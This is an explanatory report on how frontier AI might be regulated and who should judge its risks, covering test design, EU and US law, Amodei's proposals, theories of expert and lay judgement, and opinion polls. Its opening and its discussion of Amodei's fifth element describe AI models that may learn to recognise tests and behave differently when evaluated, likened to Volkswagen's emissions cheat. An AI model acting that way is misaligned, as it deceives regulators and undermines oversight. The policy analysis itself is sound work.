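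Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer precedent. Their software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected the conditions of an official emissions test, but in ordinary driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on public roads, and European regulators now require road tests as well as laboratory ones. This supports checking records of an AI system's real use as well as its test scores. However, Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written the trick into the software, so investigators could look for it there. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there would be no line of code for investigators to find.

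Failures can also spread faster than drug injuries. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an attacker who finds a weakness can use it against thousands of customers before a regulator has read the first report.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude from problems like these that regulators cannot treat deep learning models as they treat cars or drugs. They argue that a test is informative only if a causal theory connects its results with later performance. Because force equals mass times acceleration, a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds. Drug researchers likewise choose patients by traits, such as weight, that pharmacologists know affect how a drug works. Nobody knows which traits of a request affect how a language model responds.

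They illustrate this with a talking toy. A regulator tests whether it refuses dangerous requests, but all the dangerous requests happen to contain the word "help" and none of the harmless ones do. The toy could pass by refusing anything with "help" in it, then explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks for "instructions" instead.

The toy example shows a flaw in that particular test, not in testing in general. A regulator who drew secret test questions from children's real conversations would quickly expose the trick. Stanovsky and colleagues also overstate how much theory protects people elsewhere. In the 1990s, the force of inflating airbags killed children and small adults in low-speed collisions, even though those airbags had done well in standard crash tests. Regulators learned this from accident records, then changed the rules. Randomised trials are also appealing because they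 can work when there is little theory to rely on.

They are more convincing about open-ended use, where nobody can draw a representative sample of what people will ask next year. For high-risk uses, they recommend that a person approve what the model proposes. This is sensible when the person has the time and knowledge to disagree, as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis usually does. But an employee who has to approve hundreds of an agent's actions a day may soon stop reading them.

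### Aviation and the one-in-a-billion standard

Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on risk. Their guidance says that a failure that would destroy an airliner should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by test flights alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, so engineers calculate the failure rate from the design. For example, if two pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

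To make this calculation, engineers need to know how often each part fails and whether one fault could disable several at once. A language model has no parts with known failure rates, but some of the equipment around it does, such as a switch that cuts an agent off from the internet. Regulators could reasonably demand figures for that equipment.

The numbers are also only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a false reading. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The US regulator had delegated much of its safety checking to Boeing employees, which is a warning for AI, where companies do most of the testing. Authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, long before investigators had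 fully explained it.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act grants the broadest powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2025 it has required their suppliers to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training data. For models with systemic risk, suppliers must also test for weaknesses (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft.

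The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Access lets the experts run their own tests, but it does not explain the model's behaviour.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The final version of the RAISE Act resembles SB 53, but it requires faster incident reports and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers.

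| Measure | Main targets | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly those with revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
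| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed it | None | None |

For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the largest European fine would be €600 million. In California, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would pay at most $1 million for a single violation, or 0.005% of its revenue. A fine that small may deter a company less than the bad publicity from a lawsuit.

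The laws also differ on models that a company uses only internally. The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how far the Act covers an unreleased model. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries.

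There is no comparable federal law in the United States. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- systems for monitoring a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
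- an internal team to check that these systems work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to receive their reports and see that the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and the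 auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also does not define who may audit or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to minor risks and present the favourable result as a general endorsement. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but anyone who reads the accord can confirm that the definitions are missing.

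### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a federal law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, summarises them:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed outside firms would test models, with power to block both release and internal training.
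3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in banks.
4. Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. A model that crossed set levels of capability could not proceed unless safety and security had improved to match.

These elements require different amounts of knowledge. The waiting period is the easiest to check, because an inspector can compare dates with records of what the company used the model for, but someone must still decide when a model is significantly more capable. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and allows safety and security work during it. The limits of that exception could be hard to enforce, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful.

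The fifth element is the most demanding. Officials can measure many capabilities by giving a model tasks, but to tell whether safety has kept pace, they would need to know how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested. If they could not measure this, they might block every model above a certain level of capability or accept whatever evidence companies offered.

Amodei doesn't want these rules to replace existing ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but considers Anthropic's idea of good safety practice woefully inadequate. On this view, a law modelled on the company's practices would set the standard too low.

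David Sacks, arguing from the opposite side, calls the plan regulatory capture because its fixed costs would favour large companies. But according to Parekh, the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt. The objection is stronger for a new company about to reach the frontier, which would need licensed testers and resident evaluators just as it began to compete with Anthropic. The established companies would also probably have had a large say in what the tests contained.

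Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September 2026 essay that preceded this one, that Anthropic is accused of regulatory capture because it supports regulation. The risk of capture depends on details the outline leaves open, such as who would license the testers. A law could reduce that risk by charging fees in proportion to revenue and by letting a body that the companies do not control choose the tests.

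### Who has the capacity to check?

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines four popular proposals for American AI regulation: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. It finds that each faces both technical and institutional obstacles. The paper was written soon after the Biden administration's AI order of October 2023, and some of what it describes has since changed.

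Disclosure rules may require information that nobody can collect, and an agency needs expertise to verify what it receives. SB 53 and the EU AI Act now require companies to disclose a good deal of information, but verifying it remains difficult, especially for a state emergency office with many other duties.

Registration depends on criteria that may not track risk, and officials have to deal with many models and with companies that try to avoid registering. The European threshold, which is based on training computation, keeps the number of models manageable, but training computation is an imperfect guide to risk. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold.

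Licensing requires safety standards that make sense without knowing what people will use a model for. Guha and colleagues also feared that licensing would protect established companies from competition. The United States still does not license frontier models, though Amodei's plan would come close by letting officials block a release.

They had more basic doubts about auditing. No American agency was well placed to carry out audits, evaluators lacked uniform criteria, and private auditors might not be independent of the companies they examined. Outside evaluation has since grown. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models, METR has examined confidential evidence at Anthropic, and six companies have promised to hire auditors. But the gaps in the accord show that criteria and independence are still unsettled.

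Guha and colleagues also warned against regulating the wrong thing. In 2010 a company's announcement of a computer-designed life form led to a congressional hearing and fears that amateurs would soon make biological weapons, but those fears did not come true. They thought the debate about language models and biological weapons resembled that panic, since much of the same information was available on Wikipedia. That comparison looks weaker now that developers treat their own models' help with biology as a serious danger and build filters against it. Their practical suggestion has held up better: a rule aimed at laboratories and suppliers of materials may prevent more harm than one aimed at models, if laboratories and suppliers are easier to control.

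They recommended that the government collect reports of harmful incidents and oversee private auditors, and advised against creating a single large AI agency. California and the EU have acted on incident reporting. Federal policy on access to models has been less steady. According to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*, Biden's order had required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump cancelled it on the first day of his new term, then in 2026 signed an order giving the government access to models before release.

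Access is of little use without people who can interpret what they see. The FDA employs thousands of people to review drugs, and fees from drug companies cover much of the cost. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models among other duties, had about 125 staff in 2025. A fee on frontier developers could pay for more staff, but a regulator that depends on such fees may become reluctant to upset the companies that pay them.

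How auditors get paid may matter as much as how many there are. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and their plants cut pollution. Under the White House Accord, each company will hire its own auditor. A government could assign auditors and repeat a sample of their tests on the same weights, even if it can't explain how the model works.

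## What people without technical knowledge can judge

An auditor whom the company neither chose nor paid could report how often a model fails, but someone would still have to decide whether that is good enough. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws in hospital computers. A government deciding whether to allow this has to answer four questions:

1. How does the model work?
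2. How likely is it to cause harm?
3. How much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits?
4. Who should bear that risk?

Non-experts can contribute almost nothing to explaining a model's behavior, such as finding which part of it caused it to reveal a password. The likelihood of harm is also partly a technical question, but for harm to hospitals, it depends on the hospitals as well as the model. AI engineers usually don't know how long a hospital's IT staff take to install a software fix, or what happens to patients when the computers fail, but the IT staff and nurses do.

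Technical training doesn't teach anyone how much risk is acceptable, but that judgment still depends on facts. Someone who thinks a cyberattack on a hospital would only delay paperwork may accept a risk that they would reject if they knew it would also force ambulances to go elsewhere.

A release can reduce the total danger without settling who should bear the risk. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 2% chance of a serious attack in a given year, or 20 attacks on average. The release would lower the chance to 1% at 900 hospitals that have staff to repair the flaws, and raise it to 8% at 100 hospitals that don't. The average falls to 17 attacks, but the 100 hospitals face four times their previous risk. An expert can supply these figures without being able to say whether the exchange is fair. Patients at the 100 hospitals can judge that at least as well, and they may think of terms that would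 make the release acceptable, such as having the developer pay for repairs first.

In practice the questions overlap. Because of inductive risk, evaluators have already made some value judgements by the time they report a probability.

### Consent to risk

One argument for public judgement is that people have a claim not to face a serious risk without agreeing to it. On this argument, frontier models impose such risks on people who have never agreed, so those people should have a say.

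The first premise is familiar from medicine, where even a highly skilled surgeon needs the patient's permission, which the patient can give without knowing how to operate. But people impose small risks on each other all the time. Every driver endangers pedestrians, and requiring each pedestrian's consent would end driving. The premise is therefore plausible only for risks that are unusually large or that people have no fair way to avoid.

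The second premise is true of a patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker using a model the patient has never heard of. It is less clearly true of someone who chooses to ask a chatbot for legal advice, although that person may not know how often the advice is wrong.

Even if both premises hold, they cannot justify giving each person a veto, because one person could then block a model that would protect thousands of others. Individual consent has to become a share in a collective decision, and people who lose the vote have not consented in the way a patient does. Elections already give citizens such a share, so the argument doesn't show that they need another. But national elections don't give a share to everyone affected, because a model released in one country can harm people in another who have no vote there.

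People can consent to a risk even when experts are uncertain about it. Patients can agree to join a trial of a drug whose side effects nobody knows, provided the researchers tell them that the side effects are unknown. If the same standard applies to AI, a developer that cannot predict its model's behaviour should tell the people whom that behaviour may harm.

### Acceptable risk as a question of value

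A second argument is that experts have no special claim to set the acceptable level of risk, because that level depends on values and technical training doesn't make someone an authority on values. Both premises are strong, since experts who agree on the size of a risk can still disagree about whether it is worth taking.

However, this conclusion only denies experts a privilege and does not transfer it to the public. Elected representatives or judges could set the level instead. Showing that everyone should have an equal say requires the further premise that when nobody has special authority, nobody's judgement should count for more than anyone else's. Most democrats accept this premise, but some philosophers do not.

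### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

A third argument is that non-experts know things relevant to the decision that experts don't, and that experts who ignore this knowledge will make worse decisions. The best-known evidence for this comes from Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, a study based on interviews with sheep farmers in the hills of north-west England.

In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on upland sheep farms in the UK. Scientists and politicians said the effects would be negligible. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, a sample of lamb that month contained 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, 50% above the official limit. On 20 June the government banned moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected areas. Restrictions across Britain eventually covered about 9,000 farms and more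 than four million sheep.

Scientists expected the ban to last three weeks, but the government extended it indefinitely. The prediction relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where plants kept absorbing the caesium and sheep kept eating the plants. This mistake took about two years to become clear. Meanwhile, scientists advised farmers to keep their lambs until the contamination fell. Some farmers who followed this advice lost their right to compensation because they had not sold in time.

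The farmers spotted other mistakes at once. Officials suggested keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but there was so little of it that, as one farmer said, it would be "reduced to a desert in days". To test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would help, scientists fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, then quietly abandoned the experiment because of the problem the farmers had predicted.

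The farmers had a weaker case when they blamed Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex. Scientists replied that the mixture of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. Fresh Chernobyl fallout had about twice as much caesium-137 as caesium-134, while older material from Sellafield had about ten times as much. Many farmers did not believe the scientists, partly because the authorities had been secretive about a fire at the site in 1957. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest had come from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

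The farmers were therefore partly right about the source of the caesium. They knew from experience how sheep behave behind fences, but they suspected Sellafield mostly because of how the authorities had treated them before. That treatment was good evidence about the authorities' honesty but poor evidence about where the caesium came from. The farmers also believed two things about the scientists that Wynne considers contradictory if taken literally: that the scientists had known the truth all along, and that they were too arrogant to admit their ignorance.

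### Expertise without credentials

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, reply that the farmers were experts without certificates, not laypeople. Their long experience of keeping sheep on mildly radioactive grassland gave them "contributory expertise", meaning enough knowledge to add to the science. Such people belong to small specialist groups, and the rest of the population has no comparable knowledge.

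Collins and Evans distinguish this from interactional expertise, which is enough knowledge to hold a useful conversation with specialists without being able to do their work. Two groups can combine what they know as long as one of them has interactional expertise in the other's field. The farmers did not need to learn radiation chemistry as long as the scientists learned enough about hill farming to use what the farmers told them, which the scientists seemed reluctant to do.

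Collins and Evans argue that the farmers should have joined the technical discussion because they were experts, whereas a shopper worried about eating lamb has a political right to be heard. They accept both grounds for being heard but want to keep them separate. They apply the same standard to scientists, who count as ordinary citizens outside their own specialism. By this standard, an engineer who trains language models is a layperson when the subject is viruses, and a hospital's network manager is an expert on part of the danger from a model that finds security flaws.

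The reply greatly narrows the argument from non-experts' knowledge. The Cumbrian case is a good reason for AI developers to consult nurses, teachers and network managers about the places where people will use a model, but it is not evidence that the public at large knows something relevant. The farmers' knowledge also came from generations on the same hills. Nobody has used a frontier model for more than a few months before its successor arrives, so people outside the industry know their own work better, and have known it longer, than they know any model.

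### Condorcet's theorem

A large group may judge well even if none of its members knows much. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Everyone has the same probability p of being right, and one person's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. If the group has 101 members, the majority is right when at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is

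P = Σ C(101, k) p^k (1 − p)^(101 − k), summed from k = 51 to k = 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from 101. If p is above one half, P rises towards 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, P falls towards zero.

| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 45% | 43% | 16% | 0.1% |

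A crowd can therefore do better than an expert. The majority of the 101 people who are each right 55% of the time would outperform a single expert who is right 80% of the time. But the majority of three such experts, if they judged independently, would be right about 90% of the time and would outperform the crowd.

Asking more people to judge whether an AI system is safe helps only if people are right more often than not. Many might wrongly take a clean record in a few thousand tests as proof that a widely used model is safe. If most people tend to make this mistake, the majority is more likely to be wrong when more people are asked.

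Independence is just as important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters can make the same mistake without influencing one another, because they have seen the same misleading evidence. Suppose the available evidence about AI is sound three-quarters of the time and misleading otherwise, and each person is right 60% of the time when it is sound and 40% when it is misleading. Each person is then right 55% of the time on average, but the majority in a group of 101 is right about 74% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their judgments were independent. Even a group of millions could not do better than 75%, because its majority would almost always be wrong when the evidence was misleading. The same limit applies to experts who all rely on one chart.

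The theorem also requires a correct answer independent of the vote. The question of whether a model can break into a hospital's network has such an answer, but the question of whether a 1% risk of a break-in is acceptable may not. The encyclopedia notes that moral questions could qualify if, for example, a society had already settled on a standard that makes some answers correct. But the theorem applies most clearly to factual questions, which are the ones non-experts are least certain to answer correctly more than half the time.

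### Landemore's argument from diversity

In *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2012) bases the case for democracy on how differently people think. She argues that including more people usually brings in more ways of seeing a problem, and that this diversity matters more for solving problems than the ability of the group's individual members. She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one juror's doubts about a murder charge start a discussion. The others contribute details that none of them could have put together alone, and the jury acquits.

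The argument draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page. A small example from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how it works. Four possible plans, a, b, c and d, have values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Three people try to improve whatever plan they are given:

| Starting plan | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
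| a | b | a | b |
| b | b | c | b |
| c | d | c | c |
| d | d | d | d |

If each starting plan is equally likely and each person works alone, the first person does best, reaching an average value of 0.75, compared with about 0.69 for each of the others. But a team of copies of the first person gets stuck at b whenever it starts from a or b. The first and second people together can move from a to b to c to d, and they always reach the best plan.

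Romaniega objects that the theorem's assumptions largely guarantee its conclusion. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees about which plans are better, that nobody ever makes a plan worse, and that someone can always improve any plan short of the best. It also compares the diverse team with a team of identical copies of one person. When Romaniega replaces these assumptions with ones he considers more realistic and excludes the copies, he gets a theorem in which ability beats diversity.

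These objections are serious for AI policy, where people disagree about what would count as an improvement and a badly designed rule can make matters worse. The members of an AI expert panel are also not copies of one another, though those who trained in the same few laboratories may be more alike than they think. The example still illustrates that a team of able people can gain from adding someone less able who notices what they miss. That supports mixed panels, but it does not show that everyone should take part. Landemore herself observes that the benefits of diversity can appear in a group of three.

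She also concedes that majority rule will amplify a mistake that most citizens share. She thinks this is unlikely in a free society that encourages dissent, as long as voters are minimally informed about the question. It is harder for voters to be informed about frontier AI than about schools or taxes, which most people have some experience with. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Landemore discusses why elected officials, technical experts and companies should not be the only ones to decide AI's purpose and limits.

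### Brennan's case against uninformed voters

The philosopher Jason Brennan draws the opposite conclusion from voters' lack of knowledge. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* defends the principle that people who impose a high-stakes decision on others by force must be competent and reasonable, and must decide competently and reasonably. On this view, citizens can object to an ignorant electorate much as patients would object to an operation by someone with no medical training. Brennan adds that voters have little reason to become informed, since a single vote almost never changes the result.

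Brennan favours epistocracy, which gives more political power to people with more knowledge. A Cato Institute review of his book *Against Democracy* describes two versions: an exam people must pass before voting, and a council of knowledgeable people that could veto democratic decisions. Brennan (2016), in *Schleisser contra Brennan on Epistocracy, Sort Of*, denies that this amounts to rule by experts. His favourite proposal is to let everyone vote but give more weight to the votes of those who demonstrate more knowledge.

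Some replies dispute how much harm ignorant voters do. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thomas Christiano objects that Brennan's theory of how individual voters behave is too weak to show how well democracies work as a whole. Brennan answered on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2017) that even if voters' ignorance does little damage, people should still choose another system if it would work better. This fits his view that democracy is only a means to good results, but he still has to show that some other system would work better.

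Others doubt that knowledgeable voters would use their power well. Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, accuses Brennan of confusing competence with trustworthiness. A company's chief scientist may be best able to judge a model and still put the company's interests first. María Pía Méndez argues that a well-informed but homogeneous electorate would not know how less informed citizens want the government to carry out its policies (discussed in Gibbons 2022, *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*). In the hospital example, well-informed voters might approve the release without realising what it would mean for the 100 hospitals that cannot repair their own systems.

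David Estlund accepts that some people are more competent than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object. Identifying them is especially hard with AI, because an exam on how Congress works would be a poor test of a person's judgement of frontier models, and one on neural networks would favour people who work for the companies that a law is meant to restrain.

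Bagg defends democracy without assuming that voters are reliable, on the grounds that competitive elections and universal suffrage make it harder for an elite to take over the state and entrench itself. If that is right, it is useful that citizens who understand nothing about AI can vote out a government that has become too close to AI companies. This is a reason to keep the vote universal, but not to put the details of a safety standard to a vote.

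Brennan's principle also creates a problem for those who want AI experts to decide. If nobody is competent to say whether a frontier model is safe, then experts fail the test just as voters do. Read strictly, the principle would forbid anyone to impose the risk until somebody is competent to judge it.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Even people who have a right to decide usually need expert advice, and AI experts contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many others agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

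Novices usually cannot check experts' arguments, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only specialists can tell whether they are true. But novices can observe how experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly fails to, that is some evidence that the first knows more. In the dispute over Amodei's proposed law, for example, a novice could ask whether David Sacks had an answer to the point that most small firms would be exempt. Goldman warns that speed and polish are much weaker evidence, since coaching can produce them. Large AI companies can easily afford to coach the people who argue for them.

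The number of experts who agree can also mislead. Suppose an expert would call a model safe 80% of the time if it were safe and 40% of the time if it were not. If the expert calls it safe, a novice who started at 50% should now think it 67% likely to be safe, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) is about 0.67. A second, equally reliable expert who agrees after an independent investigation raises this to 80%, but one who always repeats the first expert's answer leaves it at 67%. A hundred AI experts who have all read the same company report may therefore add little evidence beyond the report itself.

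Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. A follower who chose the leader carefully may be an exception, because that choice is evidence that the leader is reliable. With AI, a novice can at least ask whether those who agree have run their own tests or had their own access to the model.

Credentials are useful for judging doctors because medical schools and licensing bodies have tested the doctors who hold them. AI has no equivalent licence. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how models are trained, but not that they can judge a biological threat. Reading notes on a later book by Collins and Evans, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), report that they consider relevant experience a better test than credentials, though no guarantee of competence. A novice might therefore ask whether an expert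 has tested frontier models or only written about them.

An expert's interests are often the easiest evidence to find. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap may partly reflect which drugs the companies chose to study, but a novice has good reason to give less weight to a company's favourable report on its own product, and more to an unfavourable one. It is hard to find anyone with no stake in AI. Developers want to sell their models, their rivals want rules that hurt competitors, and safety organisations may raise more money when people are worried. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest kind for outsiders to detect.

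He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Only a specialist can predict today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the prediction was right. Novices can therefore check experts' past predictions without understanding how the experts made them.

For the most serious AI risks, however, this test is very slow. Suppose one expert gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the coming year, another gives 10%, and a novice trusts them equally. If the year passes without a catastrophe, the novice should favour the first expert by only 52% to 48%, because the first gave this outcome a probability of 99% and the second 90%. If the experts repeated their forecasts each year and the novice could treat the years as independent, the balance would be about 72% to 28% after ten years without a catastrophe, and the models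 in question would be long out of use.

Predictions about what models will be able to do are much easier to check, often by a test within months, so novices can reasonably use them to compare forecasters. But someone who correctly predicted that models would solve hard mathematics problems may be no better than others at predicting whether criminals will use models against hospitals.

### What experts' ignorance changes

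Experts' poor understanding of an AI system usually doesn't justify giving the public a larger say on technical questions about it. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions about one generation of models, experts are right 80% of the time and non-experts 50%, which is no better than chance. If the next generation is so opaque that experts fall to 60%, their lead shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10, but non-experts are still guessing. If experts fall to 50% too, nobody knows the answer and a public vote would not supply it, though this lack of knowledge may be a reason to delay the release or gather more evidence.

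Experts who are confident and wrong can do more harm than experts who admit they do not know. The scientists in Cumbria would have given better advice if they had admitted that they did not know how long the contamination would last. Non-experts can sometimes notice such overconfidence. The farmers watched officials take readings and saw how much the readings varied. On one farm, 13 or 14 sheep failed the radiation test, and when the official tested them again, only three did. The farmers did not know the true level, but they had good reason to doubt anyone who claimed to be certain of it. Legislators can similarly ask an AI developer how its earlier predictions turned out, and treat an assurance without error margins as a warning sign.

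The less experts know about a danger, the more a decision depends on how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. If all credible estimates of the danger are too low to justify a rule, there is little left to argue about. If some are high enough and others are not, the decision depends much more on how cautious people want to be and whom they want to protect. Experts have no advantage on those questions, so more of the decision falls outside their expertise, although non-experts are no better at judging the danger than before.

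The arguments from consent and from value would apply even if experts understood AI models completely. A developer that could explain every step in its model's calculations would still need to justify exposing 100 hospitals to four times their previous risk. This is harder to justify when the model is poorly understood, because the developer cannot reliably tell the hospitals how large the risk is.

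## What polls and citizens' assemblies on AI have found

If the people who bear the risks of AI should have a say, someone has to find out what they think. A pollster asks a sample of the population fixed questions and counts the answers. The organisers of a citizens' assembly choose residents by lot, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask for recommendations. AI companies have also asked members of the public to comment on how a chatbot should behave.

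### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

On 24–28 September the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too quickly, with Democrats more likely to say so (76%) than Republicans (54%). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with little difference between the parties.

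Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared two days after those interviews ended. The poll sampled 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's Turkish report. Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned about the possibility that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People can be very concerned about a danger they consider unlikely, so these figures don't show how likely respondents thought it was. More of them feared people using AI to do harm (52%) than AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

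The best-known survey to ask experts and the public the same questions about AI is the Pew Research Center's, published in April 2025. In 2024, Pew questioned 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts drawn from authors and speakers at AI conferences. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 76% of the experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them personally. Both groups could be right about themselves, since an AI engineer probably has more to gain than a translator. The groups had similar views on regulation, with 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worrying more that the government would do too little than too much.

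American attitudes toward AI differ from those in some other parts of the world. In a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

### How far to trust a percentage

Based on AP-NORC's margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, the true share of adults who think AI is moving too fast is probably between 61% and 67%. For a simple random sample of 2,140 people, the 95% margin would be at most 1.96 × √(0.25/2,140), or 2.1 points. AP-NORC's margin is larger because pollsters count some answers more heavily than others to make the sample match the population, which reduces precision. Its 2,140 interviews give about as much precision as 1,140 unweighted ones.

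Not every pollster makes this allowance. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, gives a margin of error of 2.19 points for 2,000 adults, exactly what the simple formula yields. Demand Progress also asked respondents whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance" to develop nuclear weapons or blackmail users, and 63% said yes. The question was leading because its examples gave respondents a reason to say yes, with nothing to balance them.

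Wording matters most when people have to choose a policy. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. In a Data for Progress poll of likely voters, which Common Dreams reported in September, more than two-thirds backed a bill that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But when Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. These polls differ in their samples and dates as well as their questions, but the gap between 30% and 63% is far too large to be sampling error. The most likely explanation is that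 many people accept a pause when they have no milder option.

Support for compulsory safety standards is more consistent, with three pollsters getting similar answers from different questions. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by another advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, describes a June poll that varied the alternatives on offer. Voters preferred mandatory standards whenever they were an option, and the option of no regulation always lost. Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters chose a careful approach over rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China.

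People agree much less about who should set the standards. Balara found voters divided, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

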